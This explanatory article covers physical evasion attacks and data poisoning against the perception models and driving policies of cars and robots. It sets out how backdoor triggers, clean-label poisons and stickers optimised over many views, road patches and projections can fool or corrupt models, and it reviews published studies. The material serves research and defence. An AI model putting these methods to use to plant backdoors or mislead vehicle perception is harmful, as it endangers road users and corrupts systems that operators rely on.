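# Physical-world evasion attacks and the poisoning of robot and vehicle fleet data

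## Fooling a trained model and corrupting its training data

Cars and robots that navigate using machine learning depend on models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. An evasion attack changes a trained model's input, or the scene in front of the camera, to cause a mistake without changing the model. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that a model trained on it later makes mistakes. In vehicle fleets that learn from their own recordings, an evasion attack can also become a poisoning attack, because a scene built to fool a car may be recorded and used to train the next model.

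A sticker on a stop sign can be used to fool a trained model or to corrupt its training data. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign and filmed it from an approaching car. The classifier gave the wrong answer the team had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames and in every laboratory image. The team had built the classifier and had full knowledge of how it worked, and no automated system was driving the car. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list later physical attacks on object detectors, lane-centring systems and models that combine cameras with laser scanners.

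An attacker can instead put a sticker in a training image and label the image "speed limit". In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign classifier on data containing such examples. In the later journal version, Gu, Liu and colleagues reported that the network classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note as speed limit signs more than 90% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. They also tested it on a real sign with a Post-it note attached.

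Eykholt's team had to compute a sticker pattern that exploited weaknesses already present in an honestly trained network. The *BadNets* attacker could pick almost any sticker, as Gu and colleagues point out, because the network was trained to respond to it. But this attack required more access, since the attacker was the party that trained the network. It is much harder to say whether someone with access only to the street could get a similar result.

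### What the models take in and put out

A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Cameras supply images, laser scanners (LiDAR) supply 3D point clouds, and radar supplies distances and speeds. The model uses this data to locate and classify objects, and often to track them or predict where they will go. Separate planning software then chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it.

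A driving policy covers more of that chain in a single model. It takes in sensor data, often with a route, and outputs either a path for the next few seconds or the driving commands themselves. A robot policy similarly turns camera images and joint positions into movements of an arm or a mobile machine. A vision-language-action model is a robot model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the same design in cars.

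The type of output a model produces determines what an attack can achieve. A hiding attack stops a detector from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there. An attacker may also want a classifier to output a particular wrong class, or a policy to output a particular wrong movement. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, but they define a trial in very different ways. Eykholt's 84.8% is a share of video frames. The share of cars that would have run the stop sign could be different, because a car's software may combine many frames before it acts.

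All these models contain adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights *θ* to bring the model's outputs on the training examples as close as possible to the labels, which are the answers stored with those examples. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Evasion alters the input *x* to a trained model without changing *θ*. Poisoning changes *θ* by altering some of the training examples or their labels.

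For a perception model, the label might be a box around a sign and the word "stop". For a policy that learns by imitation, the label is the human driver's or operator's next action, so a false label is a bad manoeuvre, and the sign itself doesn't need a label.

### Poisons, backdoors and labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for these attacks. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. Its definition of poisoning includes both corrupting data and model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the weights or the training process. An attacker who can only alter a robot's or vehicle's surroundings can't carry out model poisoning.

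Poisoning can make the whole model worse, which routine accuracy tests usually expose, or it can change the output only for a few inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen cue appears. This cue, such as an object or a pattern, is called the trigger, or "backdoor pattern" in NIST's terminology. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. On a road, the attacker would have to get the trigger object into the recordings, then put it in front of a car again after the model is updated.

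A wrong-label poison is a poisoned sample with a false label, like the Post-it stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label poison has a label that a human checker would consider correct, but it can still make a network misclassify other images. In the best-known early demonstration, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered a picture of, say, a dog so slightly that a person would still label it "dog", but the network's internal representation of it resembled that of one particular picture of a fish. After the network learned to classify the altered picture as a dog, it also classified the unaltered fish picture as a dog.

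When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. This setting was unusually favourable to the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801). When they retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. The attacker also knew the network and edited image files directly, with no camera involved. The part that carries over to fleets is the route they imagined, in which an attacker leaves images on the web and waits for a data-collecting program to pick them up.

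A model can also learn a harmful association when every label is correct. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. If stickers appeared mostly on stop signs, a model could learn to treat a sticker as evidence for "stop". Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, which complicates defense.

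Authors use these terms inconsistently. Gu and colleagues use an older pair, "exploratory" for attacks at the time of use and "causative" for attacks on training. Shafahi's team uses "backdoor" for an attack that has no trigger. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, lists backdoors separately from data poisoning, whereas NIST treats them as one form of it. The survey's example of data poisoning is altering traffic sign images to mislead recognition systems, which would describe evasion just as well.

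The disagreement over "clean-label" matters most for fleets. NIST defines the term by control, meaning that the attacker can choose the training example but not its label. If a competent person does the labelling, the label will also be correct. With automatic labelling, in which a model, usually a larger offline one, assigns the labels, it may not be. If the labelling model also mistakes the stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign, the sample is clean-label under NIST's definition because the attacker did not set the label. Under a definition based on what a human checker would see, the same sample is a wrong-label poison because the label is false.

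### How the two attacks differ in practice

| | Evasion attack | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the model processes the altered scene | Once a model trained on the altered data is in use |
| What the attacker must reach | The scene or the sensor input | The training data, directly or through something that a fleet records |
| Whom it affects | Vehicles or robots at that place whose model is susceptible | Potentially every vehicle or robot with the update; for a backdoor, those that meet the trigger |
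| How long it lasts | As long as the altered object is there and the model remains susceptible | Until a repaired or clean model replaces the poisoned one |
| What ends it | Removal of the object, or a model that resists it | Repair of the model, or retraining without the poison |

Removing a sticker ends an evasion attack, but the model remains vulnerable, and another sticker on a different street may work equally well. It may also work on other makes of car, because attacks computed against one model often succeed against another. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this property, called transferability, partly to different models learning similar boundaries between classes.

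Poisoning is harder to fix than evasion. Deleting the poisoned samples from the archive does not change the weights already in the cars. Engineers first have to notice the fault, and a backdoored model may pass every accuracy test that doesn't include the trigger. They can then retrain the model, fine-tune it on clean data or prune the parts responsible. Filters that search a dataset for poisoned samples work best when those samples make up a fairly large share of it, so a careful attacker would keep the share small.

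Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned classifier of American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the new classifier's accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. In federated learning, however, where many devices train a shared model by sending in updates, most backdoors planted through those updates fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly, according to Vassilev and colleagues. How long poisoning would affect a fleet's model probably depends on whether the poisoned recordings stay in the dataset for each new round of training.

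Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. The cases they list all involve systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter, and someone fed variants of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal. A closer parallel to a car is the detector that watches an industrial plant for attacks. Operators often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals during the retraining period can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

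### The fleet learning loop

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues briefly remark that physical attacks normally count as evasion but could act as poisoning if the system under attack is still learning. A fleet that trains on its own recordings is always learning in this sense. The fleet learning loop is the cycle of recording, uploading, selecting, labelling, retraining and redeploying. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm call it a "data flywheel" and name Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian among the companies with a version of it.

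The loop begins when a vehicle's cameras and other sensors record part of a drive, or a robot logs a task. If an altered sign is in view, the log now contains a recorded attack, meaning logged sensor data of an evasion attack. Physical attacks enter the loop at this step, the only one that someone with just a sticker can reach. People who break into servers and dishonest employees have other ways in that don't require altering a physical object.

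Fleets produce far more data than anyone wants to store, so vehicles may next upload only some of it, and engineers often compress what they keep. Lossy compression discards fine detail, which could spoil a delicate adversarial pattern but would hardly affect a yellow Post-it.

The way recordings are selected for training may help the attacker. The flywheel that Abbaspour and colleagues describe is designed to find wrong predictions and labelling errors from real use, and their selection tools also pick out scenes unlike those already in the dataset. A stop sign that the model misclassifies is a good candidate on both counts if something flags it, such as a driver braking when the model would have driven on. If nobody notices the error, the recording has to be selected for some other reason, perhaps because the engineers wanted more examples of rainy junctions.

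How a recorded attack affects training depends largely on its label. A person will most likely label the image "stop sign", which may even make it useful, because adversarial training, one of the better defences against evasion, trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Automatic labelling is less predictable. Abbaspour and colleagues concede that the offline labelling models make errors nobody can foresee and that human review is slow, and they propose further models to check the labels. Because attacks can transfer between models, a pattern that fooled the car might also fool the labelling model, and conceivably the checking model.

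During retraining, the recorded attack is one example among a very large number of ordinary ones. Whether it changes the model depends on its label, how many similar recordings there are and how the training weights them. Engineers test the new model before release, but the test set can contain the same fault. Abbaspour and colleagues report that two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, include the same places in their training and test portions, which inflates the scores of mapping models. If several cars filmed the same altered sign, and the same labelling model gave it the same wrong label in both portions, the test would count the new model's error as correct.

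Redeployment sends the new weights to the fleet, which starts recording again. By then, the city may have cleaned the sign months earlier. An attacker who planted a backdoor would still have to put the trigger back in front of a camera, but an attacker whose poisoned data changed how the model classifies ordinary stop signs would not have to do anything more.

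## When a recorded attack becomes harmful training data, in theory

Corrupting a fleet's next model is a different and much harder mathematical problem than fooling a passing car with a sticker on a stop sign. But a sticker made to fool a car can also end up corrupting the model.

### The two problems

Let *x* be the camera image of an unaltered scene, *y* the right answer for it, and *f*(*x*; *θ*) the output of a model with weights *θ*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output gets further from the answer. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change *δ* within the set *S* of changes they are able to make:

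choose *δ* in *S* to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)

The weights *θ* are already in the car and stay fixed. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines *S* by limiting how much the whole image may differ from the original and what values each pixel may take. If most pixels have to keep their original values, the change is confined to one region, much like a sticker. On a street, the attacker alters the object and the camera produces the pixels, so the same sticker has to work from many distances and angles.

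In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses a set *P* of examples that will join the clean training data *D*. Training then chooses new weights *θ′*, and the attacker counts the damage on *V*, a set of images that the new model will process later:

choose *P* to maximise the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ′*), *y*) over all (*x*, *y*) in *V*,

where *θ′* minimises the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) over all (*x*, *y*) in *D* and *P* together

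This is a two-level optimisation because one optimisation (training) sits inside another. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for all the main kinds of poisoning. If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, *V* contains ordinary images. If they want particular mistakes, it contains a few chosen images. For a backdoor, the attacker wants a low loss for their chosen answer on images that contain the trigger. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) gives the backdoor version for physical triggers such as sunglasses.

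To improve a poison step by step, an attacker must know how a small change in it would alter *θ′* at the end of training. Demontis and colleagues derive this for simple classifiers. For neural networks, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call the direct calculation intractable because it requires tracing back through every training step. An attacker on the pavement also doesn't know *D* or which recordings the fleet will keep.

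Fowl's team skipped the inner problem. They computed ordinary evasion attacks against a fixed model trained on clean data, then used the altered images as training data. These images were stronger poisons than those produced by several methods designed for poisoning. An attack computed only to fool an existing model can therefore also damage a new model trained on the altered images, although Fowl's team altered image files and, in their main tests, altered every image in the training set.

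In a fleet, the attacker supplies only the scene. A labeller *h* supplies the answer, so the poison set for a single recording is

*P* = {(*x* + *δ*, *h*(*x* + *δ*))}

The labeller may be a person, the car's own model, a larger offline model, or a log of what the driver did. Because *h* depends on the altered scene, an attacker who can't write labels may still influence them through *δ*. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studies this weakness in training methods where the model guesses labels for unlabelled images and then learns from its guesses. Having people check those images would remove the weakness, but the reason for using unlabelled data is to avoid that work.

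### What each kind of label teaches

Suppose a person labels the altered sign "stop". The recording then resembles an example from adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate as

choose *θ* to minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

The part in square brackets is the evasion problem. The training algorithm solves it repeatedly as the weights change, so the model always trains on an attack aimed at its current weaknesses. A recording contains a single attack computed against an older model. As Fowl and colleagues point out, a model trained on fixed altered images only has to fit those exact images. The retrained model would probably resist the recorded sticker and close copies of it, but an attacker could compute another.

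Attack images can damage a classifier in extreme conditions even when they are correctly labeled. Fowl's classifiers did worse than random guessing on ordinary images when every training image was an evasion attack with its original label, but including one clean image for every nine altered ones restored accuracy to 85%. Fleet data is overwhelmingly clean, so this kind of general damage seems unlikely.

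If the fooled model also labels the recording, it will apply the label "speed limit". A network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

The wrong label adds no new error on the recorded sign, because the model was already misreading it. The greater danger is that the error spreads to similar images, such as dirty or half-hidden stop signs. Carlini's attack depends on such spreading. He inserted a series of blended images that led gradually from a correctly labelled example of the wrong class to the image he wanted the model to misclassify, and the wrong label spread along the series. In his illustration of a failed attempt, a single unlabelled image near the boundary between two classes gets its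 correct label. A sticker on a street sign comes with no such series. It may not need one if the labelling model already misreads the sign, but then the error will not necessarily spread to unaltered signs.

A correct label can also teach a spurious cue. When a stickered stop sign is labeled "stop", training can lower the loss by making the model rely more on the octagon, which is the resistance engineers want, or by making it treat the sticker as evidence for "stop". If the same sticker also appears on correctly labeled speed limit signs and lamp posts, it is no longer useful evidence. Otherwise, the model might later detect a stop sign wherever someone puts the sticker, which would be an appearing attack.

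A cue that appears with a correct label usually has little effect. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a trigger to correctly labelled images, but the backdoor mostly failed, even when a quarter of the images in the chosen class had the trigger. Because the network could already recognise those images from their ordinary features, training put little pressure on it to learn the trigger. The attack worked once they made the images harder to recognise, and one of their two methods was to apply an evasion attack before adding the trigger.

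This would make a recorded attack a much stronger poison than an ordinary sticker that doesn't fool any model. The attack was designed to make the sign hard to recognise, and it is also a distinctive pattern, so it could fill both roles in the method of Turner and colleagues.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found that one to three examples with a spurious pattern, among at least 50,000 training images, could teach a network the association. This only appears to contradict the point above, because they measured a weaker effect. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the probability of the associated class by more than a threshold (0.1 for datasets with ten classes). A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 would count even if the network's answer stayed the same. The clearest results also came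 from strong random noise across the whole image, and networks generally learned small local patterns less readily. A few clips could therefore make a network slightly more inclined to read a sign with a sticker as "stop", without giving an attacker control of the output.

### When the recorded action is the label

For a driving policy that learns by imitation, the recorded action is the label, so the labeller *h* is whoever was driving.

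If a human was driving and stopped at the altered stop sign, the recording already has a correct label. If the automated system was driving and went straight through, the log contains the fooled model's wrong action. If a safety driver took over partway, the log contains both correct and incorrect actions, and engineers have to decide where the bad driving ends. A human can also respond sensibly to something that exists only because of the attack, for example by slowing down for a strange projection on the road. That action is correct, but a policy trained on it may learn to slow down for the wrong reason.

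Spurious cues are a familiar problem in imitation learning, even without an attacker. In an example from *GABRIL* (2025), a policy learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, instead of when the traffic light is red. The dashboard light accompanies braking in every recording, but only because braking turns it on. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes policies that associate low speed with not accelerating, so they have trouble starting again after a stop. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse, because there are more spurious cues it can learn.

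Deliberate poisoning exploits the same weakness. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra (2025) made small edits to a dataset of demonstrations to plant backdoors in the policies trained on it. That attacker could edit the files, whereas someone with only a sticker would need the driver, human or automated, to supply the bad action.

### The gradient on one altered stop sign

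The difference between a correct label and the model's own label is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a model gives an altered stop sign a probability of 0.90 of being a speed limit sign, 0.08 of being a stop sign and 0.02 of being anything else. Before it outputs these probabilities, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. If *z* is the logit of a class, *q* is the probability that the model gives that class, and *t* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the labelled class's probability. Its gradient on each logit is

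∂*L*/∂*z* = *q* − *t*

This is a special case of a formula in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Training moves a logit opposite to its gradient, so a negative gradient makes the class more likely.

| Class | Probability | Gradient with the label "stop" | Gradient with the model's own label, "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.90 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Stop | 0.08 | −0.92 | +0.08 |
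| Anything else | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

With the label "stop", the loss is 2.53 and training raises the stop logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.92. With the model's own label, the loss is 0.11 and training raises the speed limit logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.10. At this point in training, the gradient from a correct label is about nine times as large as the gradient from a wrong label the model assigned itself. If the labeller stores all the probabilities instead of the most likely class, as Arazo and colleagues do, the targets initially equal the outputs and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a policy that trains on an action it would still take in the same situation.

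The same formula applies when copies of the image have different labels. If 80% are labelled "stop" and 20% "speed limit", the average gradient on the stop logit is *q* − 0.80, which reaches zero when the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.80. So for identical images, the wrong label determines the model's answer only if it is more common than the right one. But real clips differ, and a labelling model's errors may follow a pattern. If the labelling model mislabels the sign only at dusk, the new model could learn to misread it at dusk.

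These reassuring numbers apply to a model that trains on its own labels and starts from its existing weights. Engineers may instead train the next model from scratch. A new network that chooses among 40 kinds of sign might start by giving each a probability of about 0.025. A wrong label would then produce as strong a gradient as a correct one, about −0.975 on the logit of the labeled class.

A separate labelling model, or teacher, has a similar effect. If the car's model gives "speed limit" a probability of only 0.30 and the attack makes the teacher choose that label, the gradient is −0.70. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) describes student models that repeatedly overfit to their teachers' wrong labels, so performance stops improving after a few rounds.

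Whether a sticker made for the car's model also fools the teacher depends partly on how similarly the two models respond to small changes in the image. Demontis and colleagues measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients with respect to the image. A value of 1 means the small change that most increases one model's loss also most increases the other's, while a value near 0 means it has little effect on the other's. This approximation works best for small changes, and a sticker may be a large one. A teacher trained on much the same data as the car's model would probably be more susceptible than one with a different training history or different sensors.

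Repetition also matters, because training may process each recording many times. If repeated training on the model's own label raises the probability of "speed limit" from 0.90 to 0.99 and lowers that of "stop" from 0.08 to 0.008, the gap between their logits doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. A later correction has to close that larger gap, which is one way to understand the resistance to change that Arazo and colleagues describe.

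Engineers can also discard labels that the labelling model is unsure about. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021) describes the usual method, which uses an example only if the model's highest predicted probability for it exceeds a threshold. Carlini mentions a method with a threshold of 0.95, which would drop the altered sign at 0.90 but keep one that the model misread with a probability of 0.96. The filter therefore removes weaker attacks but keeps the strongest. Demontis and colleagues compute attacks that produce the most confident errors, because those also transfer best to other models.

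### From thousands of passes to a few clips

A recorded attack does lasting harm only if a whole series of conditions holds. As a product of probabilities,

*P*(harm) = *P*(recorded) × *P*(uploaded) × *P*(selected) × *P*(mislabelled or tied to a cue) × *P*(numerous enough) × *P*(cue shown again)

Each factor after the first is the probability that its condition holds, given that all the earlier ones did. The last factor is 1 if the poison changes how the model treats ordinary signs, because no cue is then needed. The product is zero if any condition is certain to fail, so an operator who reliably blocks one step doesn't have to block the others.

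The middle factors also give a count of the harmful clips. In an invented example, cars from one fleet pass an altered sign 200 times a day for 30 days, and all of them record it:

- 200 × 30 = 6,000 recorded passes
- 1% of these reach the company, which leaves 60 clips
- engineers or their software select half of them for training, which leaves 30
- the labeller gets 20% of those wrong, which leaves 6

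Six clips may or may not be enough. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), an attack on a vision-language-action model used only five poisoned demonstrations out of 500, or 1%. Carlini needed to control 0.1% of the unlabelled data. If the fleet trains on a million clips, six are 0.0006% of the total, and 0.1% would be 1,000. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that even a few examples can have some effect if nothing else in the data contradicts them. In this example, the other 24 selected clips contradict the six because they show the same sign with the correct label. By the earlier calculation, the 24 would outweigh the six if the images were identical.

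An outsider could estimate the number of passes from traffic counts. The rates of upload, selection and mislabelling depend on the company's internal systems, and even the company may not know how often its labeller is wrong about altered signs, because it would first have to find those signs. The estimated number of clips is proportional to each rate, so if the fleet uploads 10% of the passes instead of 1%, the six clips become 60. Nobody outside the company can calculate how many clips are enough for a production driving model, either.

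Multiplying average rates can also mislead because the conditions affect one another. If the fleet's operator looks for the fleet's errors, a sticker that fools the car may make a clip more likely to be uploaded and selected. The same sticker is also more likely than most to fool the labelling model. But operators often discover an error because a human driver intervened, and the intervention is evidence for the correct label. Software that selects for unusual scenes might choose the first few clips of the sign and reject the rest as duplicates, and more passes would then add little.

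The attacker also doesn't entirely control the final probability, which is that the cue is shown again. Dao and colleagues found that objects other than the intended trigger sometimes activated their backdoors, so an ordinary object on the street could set one off.

The labeller's errors may also be correlated, because all 30 selected clips show the same sign and the same model may label all of them. The 20% error rate could mean that the labeller gets about six clips wrong for every altered sign, or that it gets all 30 wrong for one altered sign in five and none wrong for the other four. If ten mislabelled clips were enough to change the next model, no attack would succeed in the first case. In the second case, one in five would succeed, with no correctly labelled clips of that sign to counteract it.

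## Demonstrations with altered signs, road markings, projections and light

Researchers have caused driving models to make mistakes with stickers, printed signs, road patches, projectors and flashing lights, but most of their tests left out some part of a real attack. In the best-known stop-sign experiment, a person cropped every picture to the sign by hand. Researchers tested an attack on lane-centring software by adding the road patch to recorded video, and a 2026 test with pulsed light used a stationary car. In a fleet's recordings, a stickered sign appears as a true picture of an altered scene, whereas a light aimed into the lens can spoil the picture itself.

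### Designing a pattern that works from many views

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size, angle, brightness and background all change in the camera image. A pattern that fools a model in one image file often stops working as they change. Eykholt and colleagues also note that cameras can't pick up very faint changes, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and an attacker doesn't control what is behind the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports that these difficulties led some researchers to dismiss physical attacks as infeasible.

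The usual solution is a method with the name "expectation over transformation". The attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for a single pattern that works well on average. Let *T* be a collection of transformations, each of which turns the picture of the sign into a different view of it, for example a smaller, tilted or darker one. If *a* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the problem becomes

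choose *δ* in *S* to minimise the average over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*); *θ*), *a*)

The attacker wants a low loss here, because *a* has taken the place of the right answer *y*.

In an invented example, an attacker compares two stickers across ten views. The first gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90 from straight ahead but only 0.02 in the other nine views, so its average loss is about 3.5. The second gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.60 in all ten views, for an average loss of about 0.5. An attacker who minimises the average loss would pick the second sticker, while one who considered only the view from straight ahead would pick the first, which fails almost everywhere else.

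A program generates a batch of random views, works out which small change to the pattern would most reduce the average loss, makes that change and repeats. Bold shapes that remain visible from a distance help in most views, so they reduce the average loss much more than details that help in only one.

Eykholt's team combined simulated views with photographs of real signs, because simulations can miss physical effects. They also confined the pattern to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. Morgulis and colleagues generated new random views at every step instead of reusing a fixed set, and they simulated changes in lighting more realistically.

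The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside *T*, or on models other than the one the attacker used. But it tends to produce bold patterns, which would probably survive the compression of fleet recordings.

### Stickers and printed signs

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a classifier to read the stop signs as "speed limit 45". In laboratory tests, they photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In drive-by tests, the car travelled at up to 20 mph and they classified every tenth video frame. Abstract block stickers worked in every laboratory image, while stickers spelling out "LOVE" and "HATE" worked at only ten of the 15 positions. A second classifier, which the team trained mostly on German signs, misread a new set of block stickers at 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the video frames. The method also worked on a microwave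 oven, which a general-purpose image classifier labelled a "phone" at nine positions out of ten after the team added one sticker.

The first sign classifier never gave its wrong answer, "speed limit 45", a probability above 0.79 for the block stickers, while the second gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.95 at six positions. If these classifiers were labelling fleet data, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would discard every wrong label from the first but keep several from the second.

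The main weakness of the experiment is the cropping. When the team replaced their careful crops with partly random ones, the share of images misclassified as intended fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene before it can classify it. Using data that Eykholt's team shared, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the original stickers didn't fool the detectors it tested. Eykholt's team later extended their method and fooled a detector called YOLO, so the original stickers' failure doesn't show that detectors are safe from stickers in general.

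Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman tested a sign-recognition system in a real car. They could read only its final output and had no access to its model, so they trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs and designed altered signs to fool those, hoping the attacks would transfer to the car. They expected fewer than 5% to transfer, so they first screened about 1,500 designs by displaying them on a television and photographing them from various positions. About 100 designs fooled a separate classifier from more than 90% of the positions where it read the unaltered sign correctly. The team picked some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

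On a test track in the Negev desert, the car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours of changing daylight. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's system, and those did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as a success if the system reported the limit they had chosen or, unexpectedly, froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the system ignored it.

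The 40% applies only to signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so the share for all 1,500 designs would presumably have been far lower. The experiment also tested only recognition, not steering or braking. Still, it avoided two weaknesses of the stop-sign study, because the car had to find the signs itself and the attackers knew nothing about its model. The alterations, in shades of grey, could pass for wear or sun damage, so a person labelling the recordings would probably still enter the correct speed limit.

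### Stickers and patches on the road

An attack on lane detection has to change the perceived shape of a line instead of the label given to an object. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road caused a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, to enter the oncoming lane. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* says there were three stickers. The lab's researchers had also painted three small squares into an image from the car's camera, and the lab's report says the vision software recognised them as a lane with high confidence.

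Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because drivers can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. This reply addresses the danger to the driver and doesn't dispute that the software followed the stickers. Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown the fake lane in real driving conditions. The lab's announcement doesn't give the number of trials, so it is hard to say how reliably the attack worked.

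The success of Keen Lab's sticker attack probably depended on the choice of road. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that the stickers were on a stretch without lane lines, where lane-centring systems aren't designed to operate. They tested a stronger version of the attack on roads with lane lines by adding solid white lines to recorded video. The best lines they could find succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios with 12 metres of road to draw on, and in about 54% with 36 metres. Keen Lab's stickers had covered less than 5 metres.

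Sato and colleagues designed a large patch that looks like a dirty road repair to attack the lane-centring system in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that people can install in ordinary cars. The system detects the lane lines, plans a path between them and steers along it. Because the software limits how fast the steering angle can change, a single misread frame would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The errors have to build up over many frames, and each small swerve changes what the camera films next.

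A car's steering errors change its later camera views, and optimising a patch over random views doesn't account for this feedback. The team therefore simulated the car's movement while computing the patch. With a 12-metre patch, this method succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while optimising over random views of a single frame never succeeded. With a 36-metre patch, the success rates were 100% and 50%, respectively.

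The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads. In each clip, the team tried to push the car left and then right, for 80 scenarios in total. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their estimate of a driver's average reaction time. At all three visibility levels tested, the patch succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

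All 80 scenarios were digital. The researchers inserted the patch into the recorded frames and calculated where the car would have gone. They tested a printed patch only on a paper road at 1:12 scale, with OpenPilot's own camera on a tripod. The software computed a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the team had planned, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions, from roughly sunset to an overcast midday.

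They also drove a real Toyota, feeding the false lane positions directly into the software after the lane-detection step instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. These experiments support each step from patch to collision, but no car drove over a full-size patch. Differences in glare, surface texture or suspension movement could weaken a real attack.

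### Projected pedestrians and signs

A projector or screen can display an object that a driving system treats as real. *Phantom of the ADAS*, published by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues in 2020, reported tests of such "phantoms" against two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. When the team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla travelling at 18 mph slowed to 14 mph. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for half a second and played it on a television in the road, and the Tesla, which was on Autopilot, stopped.

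The team attributed this to the training data, which contained real people and signs but no projections labelled "fake". A projection has the outline and colours of the object it imitates, so a detector that matches such features will identify it as the real object. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could in principle have revealed that the pedestrian had no depth, but it still braked.

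Both tests took place on closed roads with the equipment in a favourable position, and the projected pedestrian slowed the car by only 4 mph. Projections are also harder to see in daylight. Daylight affects screens less, and an attacker who gained control of a digital billboard wouldn't have to visit the road.

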